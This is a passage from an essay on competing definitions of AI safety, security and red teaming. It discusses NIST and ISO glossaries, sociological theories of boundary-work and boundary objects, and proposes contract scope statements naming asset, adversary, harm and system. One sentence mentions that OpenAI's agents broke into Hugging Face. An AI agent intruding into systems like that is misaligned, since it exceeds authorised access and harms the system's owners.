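The lawyer also worries that another set of distinctions could add to the confusion. A commenter on the post gives the example of "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term some people on the online forum LessWrong use because they think companies have abused the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment". The term makes its subject clear, but the commenter warns that policymakers might laugh at it.

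### Broad words and changing technology

One argument against precise definitions is that a broad term can hold a coalition together. People who worry about biased hiring and people who worry about human extinction can both support an "AI safety" institute. If its founders had to choose one problem, half the supporters might leave and the institute might never open.

A broad name is more useful for founding an institute than for deciding what the institute does next, including how it spends its money. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract word to a box with a false bottom, because people can change the ideas inside without anyone noticing. The British institute's broad name helped to attract supporters who expected it to study bias. Although its written plans from 2023 included that work, the government removed bias from the institute's focus in 2025.

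Another argument against fixed definitions is that technology changes, so a term that fits today's products may not fit later ones. For example, Lin and colleagues' list of human adversaries was only about a year old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But some definitions last longer than others. Confidentiality, integrity and availability predate language models, yet Qi and colleagues could still apply them to jailbreaks. A definition based on what someone wants to protect will probably outlast one based on a list of products. Authors can also put dates on their definitions and revise them, as Thacker offered to do.

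### Whether glossaries have settled usage

According to *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), NIST's main AI glossary is meant to make people aware of the meanings already in use for each term, "not to declare one specific meaning". Of the 511 terms with at least one definition, 218 (43%) had at least two. In July 2026 NIST was still offering a test version as a spreadsheet on its *Glossary* page and promising a final release later.

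Other organisations reuse these definitions in different ways. The N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes its definitions from NIST unless it notes otherwise. HITRUST, which certifies information security, marks some definitions in its *Glossary of Terms and Acronyms* as "adapted" because it changed NIST's wording. A glossary on ai.mil, a US military website, gives three meanings of "agent" for different contexts.

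A list of meanings helps readers understand an unfamiliar term, but it can't settle a dispute between a buyer and a vendor unless their contract specifies which meaning applies.

NIST has tried harder to establish shared terms for attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a classification and a glossary, which NIST (2025) says are meant to give a rapidly developing field "a common language". Its authors came from NIST, a university, Cisco and the British and American AI institutes. Within weeks NIST corrected their affiliations, partly because of "institutional renaming".

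The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) are preparing a document on red teaming that will include definitions and terminology, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The project began in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a work item in August 2026. ISO/IEC published its general overview of AI testing, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), before the part on red teaming was ready.

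A related draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers systems that answer text prompts with text. It treats safety as part of quality, and red teaming as one way to assess quality. But Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* describes the draft's red teaming as simulated cyberattacks by ethical hackers. So far, the standards have not settled how people use these terms. Once finished, they will matter most where a law or contract requires people to follow them.

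### Boundary-work

Agreement is harder to reach when a definition affects who gets money, authority or blame. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science to the public. He calls it boundary-work when scientists select characteristics that distinguish science from some other activity and support their claims to authority or resources.

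One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures on science in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observed facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. These descriptions suited his campaign for public money, since Britons already credited engineers with practical inventions. But Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

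Gieryn identifies three goals that make boundary-work likely:

- **Expansion:** a profession claims work that another profession already does. Tyndall wanted scientists to have more say over education and technical questions.
- **Monopoly:** members of a profession exclude rivals who use the same name. In the early 1800s, anatomists in Edinburgh denied that phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull, were scientists. The university refused the phrenologist George Combe its chair of logic.
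- **Autonomy:** a profession resists outside control by placing the blame elsewhere. In 1982 the US Defense Department blocked about 150 of 626 papers at an engineering conference for fear of helping the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was a very small source of leaks, and pointed to equipment sales and espionage.

The academy panel separated basic research from technology when it opposed controls, but stressed the connection between them when it discussed funding.

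Gieryn expected people to use the same style to separate specialties within science, and the AI fields offer likely examples. Thacker's use of "AI security" for everything resembles expansion. Security specialists who say that writing hostile prompts isn't red teaming may be defending a monopoly. A developer that attributes every harmful answer to "misuse" puts the responsibility on its users. The British government called its institute's work safety in 2023 and presented much of that existing work as security in 2025, and as with Tyndall, both descriptions could be accurate.

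Boundary-work can explain why a definition appeals to the people who propose it, but not whether the definition is good. For example, testing a model with prompts alone can't show whether an intruder could steal its weights, and this is true even if the security specialists who point it out also sell intrusion tests. Gieryn's cases also involve people who wanted to be called scientists, whereas two governments have given up the word "safety". Interests may explain that choice too, but showing this would require separate evidence of what each government hoped to gain.

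Vague terms can favour some people, just as definitions can favour whoever writes them. For example, a vendor can advertise a product as "safety tested" after checking it only for swearing. The influence of money is therefore a reason to ask who wrote a definition and who benefits from it, not a reason to leave the terms vague.

### Cooperation without agreement

People can also work together without agreeing on what their words mean. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the work of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens for his theories about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, trappers wanted money, and university administrators wanted prestige.

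Grinnell gave the collectors a standard form and precise instructions, including to record where and when they had caught each animal. The collectors could follow these without knowing any evolutionary theory, and biologists could use the results. Star and Griesemer emphasise that standardising a method is different from standardising a theory. They also write that leaving each group to its own ways would not have been enough.

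They use the term "boundary objects" for things like the specimens and forms. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise. Maps of California are another example. The collectors' maps had trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps had ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

A CVE entry fits the concept of a boundary object better than the phrase "AI safety" does. Many groups use the phrase differently, but Star (2010), in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, complained that people who used the concept had concentrated on this flexibility. She also required a structure that meets the needs of people's work, and movement between a loose shared version and more specific local ones. A software maker can use a CVE entry to track a repair, a hospital to find out which computers to update, and a researcher to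 claim credit for the discovery. They can all refer to the same number even if they disagree about what AI security is.

The museum is a hopeful example, but its participants had less to disagree about. Many of them wanted to preserve California's nature, and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander, paid for the work. A company and a researcher disputing a $20,000 bounty have opposing interests, so a shared form can record their disagreement without resolving it. Star and Griesemer also studied only one museum and describe their discussion as suggestive rather than conclusive.

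### Stating the asset, adversary, harm and system

A compromise is to keep the broad names but add a scope statement to every contract, law or report. The statement would specify what needs protection, from whom, what harm counts and which system the testers examined. This adapts Lin and colleagues' list of asset, adversary and vulnerability to cover accidents too, by listing the adversary as "none".

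Suppose the pool wholesaler's contract contains this requirement: "The vendor shall carry out AI red teaming to ensure that the assistant is safe and secure." The vendor could claim to have complied after two employees spent an afternoon trying to make the assistant swear. The wholesaler could instead write: "Before launch and after each retraining, the vendor shall carry out the two tests below and report every failure."

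| | Attack test | Ordinary-use test |
|---|---|---|
| **Asset** | Contracts and the customer price list | The health of customers who store pool chemicals |
| **Adversary** | A person or AI agent without an account, who may send 1,000 emails and telephone staff over two weeks | None |
| **Harm** | A confidential document reaches an outsider | A reply recommends a dangerous storage arrangement |
| **Tested system** | The whole product, including its connectors, memory and approval rule | The same product, with six months of customer notes in its memory |

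The contract should also list the risks that the tests don't cover, such as theft of the model's weights from the vendor's server, and say who will handle them. The vendor can still call the work AI red teaming, but the contract determines what the vendor has to do.

The new wording also makes the wholesaler decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the ordinary-use test covers *n* representative questions and finds no dangerous replies. The highest failure rate, *p*, that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of:

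*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For 3,000 questions, *p* is about 0.1%. If customers ask 500 such questions a day, the assistant could still give dangerous advice every other day. To be similarly confident of no more than one dangerous reply a month, the wholesaler would need about 45,000 questions without a failure. The original requirement that the assistant be "safe" did not specify how often dangerous advice would be acceptable.

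Scope statements could also help the legislators in Qi and colleagues' example. If a draft law had a line for the adversary and the legislators wrote "none", the academics would see that it left out attacks. A law can't list every asset and attacker in advance, so legislators might require developers to specify them and a regulator to set minimum standards. Without those standards, a developer could choose an adversary so weak that its product was certain to pass.

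The approach also would not help Thacker's learner, who still has to search for a field by name. A small buyer may not know which adversaries to include, and a statement written before July 2026 might well have listed only people. A template from outside may not suit anyone's work. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* suggests that designers can focus on the object and neglect the process that makes it useful. Star and Griesemer found that no single person or group had designed the museum's boundary objects, which emerged as people worked together. The wholesaler's teams would probably have to change the form after using it a few times.
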